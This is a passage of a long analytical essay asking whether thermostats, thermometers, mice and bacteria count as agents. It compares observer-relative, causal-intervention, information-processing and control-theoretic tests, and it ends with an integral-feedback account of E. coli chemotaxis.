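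For wall-following, the paper's likelihoods imply a gap of 25.46, but the agent's final probability in the results table implies a gap of 17.24. Either gap strongly favors describing the triangle as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, and that the rule "turn right at a wall" removes this temptation. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the score of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, not that it had no goal.

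Another path went toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device mixture scored 64.49 and the agent mixture, restricted to a single fixed goal, scored 92.14, where a lower score means a better description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent mixture's score fell to 30.30. The path was the same, but the agent description became the better one because the observer had considered an additional kind of agent.

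Considering every possible description does not avoid this problem. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version that includes all computable rules and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by a program that is longer only by the fixed length of the planner. This limits the agent description's advantage, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs that take a long time to run increases the advantage, but if the agent's planning time is not counted, nearly everything may look like an agent. To handicap agent descriptions, Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the weight of each goal, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They offer this as an example, and a different handicap would move the line between agents and devices.

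The method handles Dennett's examples well. A stone that "wants" to reach the ground should take the shortest path, so its curved path counts against describing it as an agent. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves only reacts to the board, but a full account of its reactions would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. For a thermostat, the switching rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. If the thermostat were wired to a cooler by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room, which fits the switching rule better than the goal.

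A thermometer is better described as a device than as an agent. Describing it as trying to show the right temperature works in water of a steady temperature, but the goal has to include the table that matches heights to temperatures, because that table defines which height is "right". The device rule is little more than the same table, so the agent description only adds the word "trying". The two descriptions make different predictions when someone moves the thermometer from cold water to warm. An agent that wanted to show the right temperature, and could move the column freely, would put it at the new height at once. The real column rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so the agent description has to treat every reading on the way as a mistake. A device rule that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each second predicts all of these readings. The agent description can match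 them if the goal is to approach the right height at exactly that rate, but that goal is the device rule again.

Describing a system as an agent is probably more clearly useful for an amoeba that follows food than for a thermostat. The amoeba's body takes a different shape each time, so the details of its movement would be hard to capture in a short list of reactions, but its direction depends on where the food is.

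### Agency as a failure of prediction

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a LessWrong post, also makes agency depend on the observer. It argues that people see an agent when they fail to predict something, whereas Dennett counts a system as an agent because treating it as one lets people predict it. When a commenter asked whether this was just the intentional stance, the writer replied that it is less a stance than an involuntary reaction people have when their predictions fail.

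In the grid world, the triangle that went straight to its balloon was easy to predict and was clearly an agent by the scores. The random triangle was the hardest to predict, and its probability of being an agent was only 0.08. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than both mixtures, so neither had captured any pattern in the triangle's movement. The device mixture got the other 0.92 because it predicted slightly less badly and the method allows only two answers, not because random movement is typical of devices.

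The post had already made an exception for randomness that people expect, but commenters weren't satisfied. One pointed out that dice and coins don't seem much like agents to most people, and suggested that seeming like an agent requires a mixture of pattern and surprise, in which predictions beat chance but are occasionally very wrong. A second thought the impression of agency comes from not understanding a thing, since people understand coins without being able to predict them. A third called unpredictability a red herring, arguing that weak video game players seem robotic because they are predictably wrong, while a player whose moves were predictably right would seem to be thinking well.

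A commenter raised a different objection to the tornado example: if a tornado followed someone around whatever they did to escape, that would be evidence that something was steering it. The writer answered that the person's own movements might be disturbing the air and deflecting the tornado without their knowing. The commenter asked by what mechanism, and offered real cases of following: a bumper sticker follows its car, iron filings follow a magnet, objects near a planet follow the planet, and a dog follows its master. Only the dog uses energy to follow. That is close to the condition that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set in 1943, and it doesn't depend on how surprised anyone is.

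Another comment, close to the method of Orseau and colleagues, proposed that people assign a mind to a thing when its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, is greater than that of its goal. This fits AlphaGo, whose workings take much longer to describe than its goal, and it explains why complicated things so often seem like agents without attributing this to the observer's confusion. The post may be right about when people *feel* they are facing an agent. As a commenter said, it may have been safer for our ancestors to see agents that weren't there than to miss real ones, and a feeling with that history would give many false alarms.

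### The observer's choices

The grid-world verdicts depended on which goals the observer considered and on whether a goal could change along the way. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement of agency depends on choices like these, which they call a reference frame. They go through a four-part definition of agency to show where it depends on each choice.

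An observer must first draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Likewise, the boundary of a learning program could contain its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or just the network's last few layers. The best policy for the program can depend on which boundary the observer chooses.

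The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings seems to meet this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Harder cases require a model of what causes what, and *Discovering Agents* had already said that its test for agents is relative to the variables in the model. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which plausible set of variables is chosen.

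Goals are a bigger problem, since anything with outputs behaves *as if* it had one. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting has the goal of giving that setting, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face a standard version of this problem, because a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness in explanation, to tell meaningful goals from empty ones.

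Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts if responding differently to different temperatures is enough, but not if its rule has to change, because that rule is fixed. Abel and colleagues think an observer has to choose which changes matter before the question has an answer.

They conclude that any system's agency is relative to a frame, and that the choices in the frame are arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not formally define a frame or prove the claim.

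The first half of the conclusion is convincing, but the second half doesn't follow from it. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it against the train or the track, but the choice isn't arbitrary when calculating the train's stopping distance. Most of the argument shows that there are two frames that give different answers for the same system, but one could still be much worse than the other.

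The choices made in describing a thermostat are less free than they look. The box on the wall can't regulate a room without the heater, so anyone interested in regulation has a reason to include the heater in the system's boundary. The zero reward fits every path in the grid world only because it rules none out. It makes every move equally good, so the best prediction it allows is a probability of 1/4 for each. Over the triangle's 25 steps of circling, that prediction would score about 34.7, much worse than the device mixture's 18.01. The thermostat responds but does not learn, and both statements are true in any frame. The two verdicts on whether it adapts seem to conflict only because "adaptation" is used for both responding and learning.

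Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and ask which principles for choosing one are defensible. That is a sensible question, but it assumes that the choice is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense. Simplicity and predictive power are both candidates, and either would rule out describing a rock as an agent that wants to be taken for a rock.

A further objection is that frame dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, so that a biologist's report that a cell pursues food is really a claim about biologists. Part of the frame can be specified in a way that answers this objection. Once someone has specified which air they mean, whether a thermostat regulates it doesn't depend on who is looking. It regulates the air at its sensor and not the air next door. The objection is harder to answer for goals. If a goal is meaningful when it is *useful* to explain the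 system by it, then it matters for whom it is useful, and an engineer, a householder and a Martian will give different answers about the same thermostat. Avoiding this would require a test for goals that depends on how the system works and not on what helps an observer.

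## Tests that look inside the system

The commenter who brought up the thermometer asked what a research programme on its agency would look like. It could use at least three published tests, each with a procedure that could be carried out on a thermometer as well as on a thermostat. In the first, the experimenter disturbs the system and watches whether it recovers. In the second, the experimenter changes the effects of the system's actions and watches whether its behaviour adapts. In the third, the experimenter compares inputs with outputs over time to find out whether the system's way of responding is changing.

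### Disturb it and see whether it recovers

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x, then repeatedly works out the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that slope. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41421, because each step depends only on the current x. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their values were overwritten this way.

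Flint writes as if this worked from every starting number, which isn't quite right, because the basin has an edge, as he says all basins do. The expression (x² − 2)² is also zero at minus the square root of 2, and a starting guess of −1 ends there. From a guess of 30, the slope is so steep that the next guess is about −78, and later guesses swing further and further out.

Suppose a mercury thermometer is in a room at 20 °C. Someone warms the bulb with a finger until the thermometer reads 30 °C, then lets go. If the temperature difference between the mercury and the room shrinks by 63% every 30 seconds, the thermometer will read 23.7 °C after half a minute, 21.4 °C after a minute and 20.2 °C after two. If someone cools the bulb with ice instead, the reading rises back to 20 °C once the ice is removed. The mercury fails to return only if it freezes, at −39 °C, or the glass breaks. It returns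 to the same height from a wide range of others, so the thermometer seems to pass the test.

Flint doesn't work through this case, but he accepts a very similar one, a ball in a valley. The ball will roll to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves or pushes it on the way. The system is robust to little else. For example, if the ball turned into a cube, it would stay where it was. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would make the system more robust, since the robot could lift the ball over a barrier. Flint treats the difference between the valley with and without the robot as one of degree.

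Some systems fail the test because they don't correct for disturbances. If someone moves one of several billiard balls while they are bouncing around a table, they all come to rest in different places than they otherwise would have. A satellite that gets a push goes into a new orbit and stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if someone takes a molecule out, it has no tendency to go back in.

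The thermometer passes only if its target set is small, as the definition requires, and that depends on what we count. Flint concludes that the universe isn't an optimizing system, or is only an extremely weak one, even though it is moving toward thermodynamic equilibrium. This is because nearly all possible arrangements of its particles are already at or near equilibrium, so the target set takes up almost the entire basin. A thermometer in a room is also moving toward equilibrium. If we count heights of the column, the target is one height among many. But we could instead count arrangements of all the molecules in a sealed room with a given amount of energy. The mercury and the air have the same temperature in nearly all of those arrangements, so the target set is enormous.

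He insists on describing the physical configuration of the whole closed system, which favours counting the possible states of its molecules. The thermometer then fails the test, but so does the ball in the valley. The ball comes to rest by losing its energy as heat to the ground and the air, and that energy can be spread among molecules in vastly more ways than it can be concentrated in a moving ball. His own example passes only if we count positions of the ball instead, and the definition has no rule for choosing what to count.

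The thermostat's case is clearer. Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors, and someone opens a window in the room from the earlier example and shuts it once the room has cooled to 14 °C. The heater brings the room back to 20 °C in a little over three hours. As long as the fuel lasts, the loop keeps the room 15 degrees away from equilibrium with the outdoor air, whereas the thermometer only approaches equilibrium with its surroundings.

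Of Flint's measures, retargetability separates the thermostat from the thermometer most clearly. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a new target and leaves it just as robust. A digital thermostat stores its set point as a number in memory, so changing a few bits is enough to make the room return to 17 °C after every disturbance. No such change to a ball would make it roll to a different place. Sliding a thermometer's scale changes the number beside the top of the column, but the mercury still goes to the temperature of the room. Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent.

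The test still can't show that the thermostat is an agent. Flint holds that optimizing systems are a wider class than goal-directed agents. His example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree, which grows toward its full size and will sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts it down. He also thinks that we can't in general pick out the part of a system that does the optimizing. A person trying to earn money needs a liver, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the optimizer. So the test applies to the room, heater and thermostat together, not to the thermostat alone.

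One reviewer of the essay thought it left out something essential, because the reviewer considered agency to be optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat can do this across a range of weather, but in all of those worlds switching the heater on makes the room warmer.

### Change what its actions do

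*Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent if it would change its rule for choosing what to do if its actions had different effects. The idea is that an agent acts because of what it expects the action to bring about. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plumber's plug would. But if the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have chosen a bigger plug, while the rock would have been the same size.

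The main worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that has learned this will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, because choosing left then makes it more likely to slide right.

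The experimenter works with two sorts of variable, events and *mechanisms*. Events include the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each event has a mechanism that fixes how it depends on other events, such as the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice or the usual place of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the mouse's rule changes. The experimenter's change must last many trials so that the mouse can discover it.

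Two more interventions show what the adaptation is for. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese will stop adapting. If its choice still moves it but its position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, it will stop caring about the ice. The mouse therefore values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means of getting it. In the paper's terms, the mouse's choice is a decision and the cheese is its utility.

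For the thermostat, *Discovering Agents* proposes altering the heater so that it cools. Suppose the altered unit can cool the example room to 30 degrees below the outdoor temperature. When the room drops to 19.5 °C, the contact closes as before, but the room then cools faster. The contact stays closed, and if it is 5 °C outdoors, the room cools toward −25 °C. The thermostat fails the test because its switching rule stays the same, even if the experimenter repeats this every night for a year.

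The sensor registers that the room is getting colder while the contact is closed, but the device fails because no part of it uses that information to change the rule. A person in the same room would soon notice and switch the device off.

If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too warm. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent, and says much the same of programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't after training ends.

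A system has *independent* agency if it would itself adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, and *inherited* agency if only its makers, its training or its evolutionary history would have adapted. Inherited agency explains why a thermostat's behaviour looks sensible even though the thermostat can't revise it. A knee-jerk reflex also has inherited agency, since evolution would have produced a different reflex in animals whose legs worked differently, but a person can't change their own reflex just because it is inconvenient.

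A thermometer then has inherited agency too, and an appendix to *Discovering Agents* comes close to saying so. It models a thermometer with three variables: the blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the reading is correct. The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale, so the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the correct reading its utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer itself a decision. The paper calls this reasonable because somebody did decide to produce that kind of thermometer to get correct readings.

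But the variable in that model is which thermometer was built, not the height of the mercury, which the designer doesn't choose at any given moment. The appendix shows that people made the thermometer for a purpose, which nobody doubted. The same procedure would show this for a teaspoon or a bottle cap.

Both the thermometer and the thermostat fail the causal test alone and pass it with their makers, so the test can't tell them apart. This is a weakness if agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, because only the thermostat steers the room's temperature. The test detects whether a system can change the means it uses to reach a goal. A device can hold a variable steady against many disturbances without this flexibility, as long as its one means keeps working.

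The flexibility that the thermostat lacks is easy to add, which is a reason to doubt that its absence is what makes the thermostat a mere device. Suppose a manufacturer adds a chip that closes the contact for ten minutes every evening, records whether the room gets warmer or colder, and reverses the switching rule if the room gets colder. If someone then replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will have a new rule by the following day, and it will have passed the test without help from its designers.

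A critic could reply that the thermostat's rule was always "try it, then do what works", and that the chip carried this out both before and after the swap. But this reply would also count against the person who notices the cold and switches the unit off. *Discovering Agents* avoids the problem by using repeated trials. Whatever varies within a trial is an event, and whatever settles down over many trials is a mechanism. The experimenter has to choose how long a trial lasts, and the verdict depends on that choice. If a trial lasts a few minutes, the chip changes the thermostat's rule between trials, and the thermostat is an agent. If a trial lasts a whole day, the evening test happens within it, the rule stays fixed, and the thermostat is not an agent.

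The paper's guarantee that the procedure finds the right agents also depends on strong assumptions. The strongest is that every agent responds in the best possible way to each change. The procedure could therefore miss an agent such as a mouse that never learned to handle the ice.

### Watch how inputs become outputs

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also think that a system must be able to change its own rule to have agency, but they try to detect this from its inputs and outputs. They distrust judgements based on success, because the best poker player at a table may lose through bad luck. They sort systems into three classes and hold that only those in Class III can have agency, though being in Class III isn't sufficient. They don't commit to a full definition of agency.

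In each class, I is the input, R the output and ε random noise with an average of zero. A Class I system follows:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

Here α is a factor that may drift over time but never depends on the input. The output is simply a scaled copy of the input, so anyone who knows α can remove the noise and recover the input. An electrical resistor is an example. For Class II:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

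T stands for a fixed operation that may filter, threshold or reshape the input. The paper's prose adds that a Class II system has internal states that carry a memory of past inputs, and that it changes the input in a way that nobody can reverse. In Class III, the operation itself changes from one step to the next:

R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

G is a rule for updating the operation in the light of the last output. Biological neural networks are among the paper's examples.

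To illustrate the classes, Kagan and colleagues simulate three devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor and a modified memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past current or voltage. They drive each device with a smoothly oscillating input and plot output against input. The switch gives two straight lines, which they interpret as no memory. The memristor gives a loop, because the same voltage produces different currents when it is rising and when it is falling, and the loop stays the same from cycle to cycle. The modified memristor also adjusts its own sensitivity to keep its internal activity near a target level. Its loop slowly shifts, which is the sign of Class III.

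A thermostat is in Class I according to this simulation, but the simulated switch works like the timer from the earlier heating example, not like a thermostat. Its factor α alternates between an on value and an off value at equal intervals, regardless of the input. The simulation shows that a timer has no memory of the temperature, which is unsurprising.

The written classification is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but both phrases describe the same kind of device. "Bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that switches between fully on and fully off.

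By the paper's own definitions, the thermostat in the example does not belong in Class I. When the heater is on, the room is fairly cold, but it could be at 12 °C or 17 °C, so the input cannot be recovered. The thermostat also has a memory. At 20 °C, the heater is on if the room is warming from 19.5 °C and off if it is cooling from 20.5 °C. Plotting the heater's state against the temperature would give a loop, which the paper takes as a sign of memory.

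The thermometer's place is more surprising. The lag of its mercury follows the equation:

dR/dt = (I − R)/τ

R is the reading, I is the temperature outside the bulb, and τ is the time the gap between R and I takes to shrink by 63%. The same equation describes an RC low-pass filter, a resistor and a capacitor that smooth out rapid changes in voltage. The thermometer's glass resists the flow of heat the way the resistor resists current, and its mercury stores heat the way the capacitor stores charge. Kagan and colleagues put RC filters in Class II, so the thermometer belongs there too, one class above the on/off thermostat as they first describe it.

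This is easy to check with a water bath. Suppose τ is 10 seconds and the bath's temperature swings 10 degrees either side of 20 °C about once a minute. The reading will swing only about 7 degrees either side and trail the bath by about 8 seconds. When the bath passes 20 °C, the thermometer will read roughly 15 °C if the bath is warming and roughly 25 °C if it is cooling. A plot of the reading against the bath's temperature therefore forms a loop.

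But the thermometer doesn't fit the description of Class II either, because its input is recoverable. Rearranging the equation gives I = R + τ dR/dt, so anyone with a clean record of the readings can work out the outside temperature at every moment. The same is true of the memristor, the paper's main example of Class II. Its internal state changes at a rate that depends only on the current and the state itself, so anyone who has recorded the current for long enough can work out the state, then the resistance, and then the voltage.

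The trouble is that the boundary between Class I and Class II runs together two properties that can come apart:

| Device | Has memory | Input recoverable from output | Class in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | no | yes | I |
| Switch with a single threshold | no | no | I and II |
| Thermometer with lag (as an RC filter) | yes | yes | II |
| On/off thermostat | yes | no | I and II |

None of this affects the main claim, which is about Class III. Kagan and colleagues could revise the lower classes and still hold that an agent must be able to change its own way of responding. Ordinary thermostats and thermometers seem unable to do this, so neither would count as agents, which agrees with the result of the causal test.

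The boundary of Class III also has a problem. After a mercury thermometer has been in boiling water, its glass bulb takes some time to shrink back completely, and until then the thermometer reads very slightly low. The way it converts temperature into height therefore depends on what it has read before, as the equations of Class III require. The obvious reply is that the glass is just a slow-moving part of the thermometer's state, and the rule that relates state, temperature and height hasn't changed.

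That reply is right, but it applies equally to the modified memristor. The memristor's sensitivity changes slowly according to a fixed equation, and if we count it as part of the state, the device drops into Class II. In general, if G never changes, we can add T_t to the internal states and describe any Class III system as a fixed rule with a longer memory. The paper comes close to saying this when it explains that the transformation is itself a state variable. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on an observer's frame, but someone has to decide which quantities count as the rule and which as the state before their test can classify a system. The same question arose for the thermostat with the self-testing chip.

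The difference between responding and learning may still be real. A thermometer's glass changes without making the readings better, whereas the self-testing chip changes the rule because the old one was driving the room away from 20 °C. The equations for Class III don't capture this difference, since G depends on the system's output and not on what that output led to. The paper's prose does mention the outcome of earlier behaviour, and an equation that included that outcome would be a better condition for agency and much closer to the causal test.

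### A threshold or a matter of degree

The commenter in the 2022 exchange who suspected a threshold of complexity asked about electrons, which get different results on the three tests. When an electron in a hydrogen atom absorbs light and jumps to a higher energy level, it normally soon drops back to the lowest one, so it returns to its target about as reliably as a ball returns to the bottom of a valley. It fails the other two tests because changing the consequences of its movements won't change the laws that govern them, and its past leaves no trace in how it responds to the next pulse of light.

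Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, defend a scale of agency with no sharp cut-off. They start by calling a thing goal-directed if it finds its way to a course from various starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. They think this happens when something large, which they call a field, guides a smaller thing inside it. Polarised light from the sky guides a dung beetle in a straight line away from the dung pile, and gravity guides a rock to the bottom of a well. Both are goal-directed, although the rock only minimally.

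Babcock and McShea argue that agency needs guidance from within. When part of a beetle's brain directs a smaller part, which in turn directs the muscles of a leg, the beetle is directing itself, because the guide and what it guides are both parts of it. An animal has more agency when it has more of these nested levels and more such systems working side by side. A falling rock has a negligible amount, a bacterium has some, a beetle has much more and a human has the most. They also give some agency to nonliving things such as hurricanes, because the rotation of the whole storm shapes the eye and the eye wall inside it.

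The paper doesn't discuss thermometers, but a thermometer would rank as low as the rock, since its guidance comes from the air around it. The thermostat is harder to place. The box itself has little nesting, but a heated house has more, because the warm air fills the house and guides the small sensor within it, which then switches the heater. The house might therefore have more agency than the thermostat. That sounds odd, but it fits what happened when someone cut the wire to the heater.

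A less welcome consequence of Babcock and McShea's view is that outside guidance reduces agency. A bacterium following a trail of food has less agency, they say, than one swimming aimlessly, even though the aimless one will starve. Likewise, a beetle gains agency when an experimenter covers its eyes and it can no longer find its way. They accept this, and say that organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

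This scale seems to measure independence from the surroundings, which is different from steering. By the same reasoning, wrapping a thermostat's sensor in thick insulation would give the thermostat more agency, because the air would influence it less, even though it would stop controlling the room's temperature. A system can't hold anything near a goal unless its surroundings affect what it does, so the scale is backwards on this point.

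Counting levels is also imprecise. Babcock and McShea call the link between nesting and agency heuristic, and there is no agreed unit for a level. Their scale does help with the electron, though. An electron has no known parts, so there is nothing inside it for anything to direct, and its agency is zero. Agency can have a threshold and still vary by degree above it, just as many people have no savings and the rest have different amounts. The participants in the exchange treated a threshold and a difference of degree as incompatible.

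The causal test could give a scale of this kind if we counted how many changes in the effects of its actions a system can adapt to. An ordinary thermostat and a thermometer would score zero. The thermostat with the self-testing chip would score one, because it can cope with a reversed heater but not with a heater that works only at night. A mouse can adapt to many changes, and a person can adapt even to a change that somebody has only described. The amoeba's score depends on whether a single cell can learn from the effects of its own movements, which experiments on cells would have to determine.

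## The case that agency can be separated from its material

An experimenter can disturb a system, or change what its actions do, without knowing what the system is made of. A thermostat with a metal strip and one with a chip would get the same results. People who think that agency is independent of the substrate can argue as follows:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends on how its sensing, its goal and its actions are causally related.
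2. Systems made of different materials can have the same causal relations.
3. So systems made of different materials can have the same agency, and the material matters only because it makes these relations possible or impossible.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. If it is true, any two systems with the same relations have the same agency, and the second premise adds only that some such pairs are made of different materials. Someone who thinks only living things are agents has to either deny the first premise or say that agency requires some relations that household devices lack, such as self-maintenance.

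### Functional states and levels of explanation

The argument adapts functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. Hilary Putnam gave the view its classic form in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He argued against the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. That theory requires a single such state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are all in when they feel pain, and that nothing could be in without feeling pain. Putnam thought it far more likely that an octopus and a human share a *functional* state. He described such states with a machine table, which lists how likely each next state and output is, given the present state and input.

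A thermostat's table contains only its two switching rules, at 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C, with no information about whether the device is made of metal or silicon. One can accept this as an account of how a thermostat controls temperature and still reject Putnam's account of pain.

In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation: what a system computes and why, which procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. His example was a cash register. It adds up prices because addition gives the same total whatever order the goods come in. It may add digit by digit and carry, using either cogs or transistors. At the same three levels, a thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C, compares the temperature with two thresholds, and uses a bimetallic strip or a chip to do so.

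Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand the flight of birds by studying only feathers. The comparison supports a modest independence from material. The same aerodynamics applies to birds and aeroplanes, but a wing has to be light and stiff, which rules out most materials.

None of this answers the commenter who brought up the thermometer in 2022. He doubted that there is much to study in agency apart from its substrate, and a table with two rules rather supports him. A better reply would need a form of organisation that is found in both machines and living things and explains something surprising about both, and integral feedback is the best candidate.

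### The bacterium's problem

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims in straight runs of about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a random direction. *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course on biological circuits, explains that the cell is too small to compare a chemical's concentration at two places at once. It compares concentrations over time as it swims. When the concentration of an attractant, a chemical it swims toward, rises, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs toward higher concentrations last longer. Biologists call this way of navigating chemotaxis.

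When the concentration goes up and stays up, the tumbling rate falls at once, then climbs back to its old value over several minutes. This adaptation works over more than five orders of magnitude in concentration. Without it, the method would fail in rich surroundings, because the cell would already hardly tumble at all and a further rise could make no difference.

The cell's receptors switch between an active and an inactive form, and the active ones send a chemical signal that makes the cell tumble. Attractant makes receptors less active. An enzyme called CheR makes them more active again by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. Adding tags could push the activity back up, but it is harder to see why the cell adds exactly the right number, whatever the old and new attractant concentrations were.

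### Why an accumulated error disappears

Engineers had solved the same problem long before. Suppose a controller has to keep a variable y at a set point r. It contains a store, z, which changes at a rate proportional to the error:

dz/dt = k(r − y)

The store z therefore holds the sum of all past errors, multiplied by k, and the controller's action depends on z. If a constant disturbance begins and the system eventually settles, then dz/dt = k(r − y) = 0. Since k isn't zero, r − y must be zero, so y is exactly at its set point.

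Neither the size of the disturbance nor the exact value of k appears in this derivation. Any remaining error, however small, keeps changing the store, which keeps changing the action. The derivation does assume that the system settles, which it may not do if the controller reacts too strongly, and that the controller has enough power left to counter the disturbance.

The room from the earlier heating example can show the difference this makes. With a heater that adds up to 30 °C, and that can now run at any fraction u of full power, the room's temperature T changes as follows, with t in hours:

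dT/dt = 0.1 × (T_outdoors + 30u − T)

A *proportional* controller sets the power according to the present error, for example u = 0.5 × (20 − T). It can never hold the room at 20 °C on a cold day, because at 20 °C the error is zero and the heater is off. A Glossary for Systems Biology's *Integral Control* gives this as the reason engineers add integral action: proportional control normally leaves a steady error. One could add a fixed 50% of full power, but like the timer in the earlier example, that is right only when it is 5 °C outdoors. The third controller adds a store instead:

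u = z + 0.5 × (20 − T), with dz/dt = 0.2 × (20 − T)

| Controller | Room when it is 5 °C outdoors | Room when it is −5 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 19.1 °C | 18.4 °C |
| Proportional plus a fixed 50% | 20.0 °C | 19.4 °C |
| Proportional plus a store | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C |

Suppose the outdoor temperature drops suddenly from 5 °C to −5 °C. With the third controller, the room cools by almost half a degree in the first 75 minutes, then recovers to within 0.02 °C of the set point after eight hours. The accumulated error over those eight hours is about 1.67 degree-hours. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives about 0.33, which raises the store from 0.5 to 0.83, the fraction of full power the room needs at −5 °C.

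### The same equation in a cell

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that the bacterium adapts in a similar way. Earlier models got exact adaptation by choosing the reaction rates very precisely, much as the second heater controller gets 20 °C by having the right fixed power for one kind of weather. Barkai and Leibler made two assumptions about the enzymes instead. CheR is always working as fast as it can, so it adds tags at a constant rate. CheB removes tags only from *active* receptors. In the simplest version of their model, in which only tagged receptors can be active, the number of tagged receptors E changes as follows:

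dE/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

A is the activity, meaning the number of active receptors. V_R is the rate at which CheR adds tags, V_B is the fastest rate at which CheB can remove them, and K is the activity at which CheB works at half that rate. V_B has to be larger than V_R. Setting dE/dt to zero gives the activity at which the two enzymes balance:

A* = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula, so the activity has to return to A* whatever the concentration is. A little algebra makes the resemblance to the heater plain:

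dE/dt = (V_B − V_R)/(K + A) × (A* − A)

This is the set point minus the present value, multiplied by a positive number, as in the equation for the heater's store. In the cell, the methyl groups are the store, and the multiplier varies with the activity instead of being constant as it is in the heater. It is never zero, so the derivation still works.

With V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K = 1, for example, the activity settles at 0.5. If attractant suddenly halves it to 0.25, CheB removes tags at a rate of 3 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6, while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Tags accumulate and raise the activity until it is back at 0.5. Giving the cell 50% more CheR doubles the set point to 1, but the activity still returns exactly to that new set point after a disturbance.

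The assumption about CheB is essential. In another version of the model, given in the course chapter, CheB also removes tags from inactive receptors. The balance then depends on how many receptors are inactive, and therefore on the attractant, so adaptation is exact only if the enzyme levels are carefully matched. The set point A* results from which enzyme acts on which form of the receptor, and how fast; no molecule in the cell stores that number or subtracts anything from it.

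### Changing the protein levels

In a fuller model, Barkai and Leibler started with a version that adapts almost perfectly, made 6,157 altered versions by changing its reaction rates and enzyme amounts at random, and simulated adding a large dose of attractant to each. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting versions still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied a great deal. From this they predicted that in real cells with different amounts of the enzymes, the precision of adaptation would stay the same while the speed of adaptation and the resting tumbling rate would change.

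Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living bacteria. They engineered cells whose CheR level they could set with a chemical, then recorded under a microscope how often the cells tumbled before and after they added a saturating dose of attractant. The course chapter reproduces the measurements. In the table, a precision of 1 means that the tumbling rate returned exactly to its old value.

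| CheR, compared with normal cells | Time to adapt | Resting tumbles per second | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
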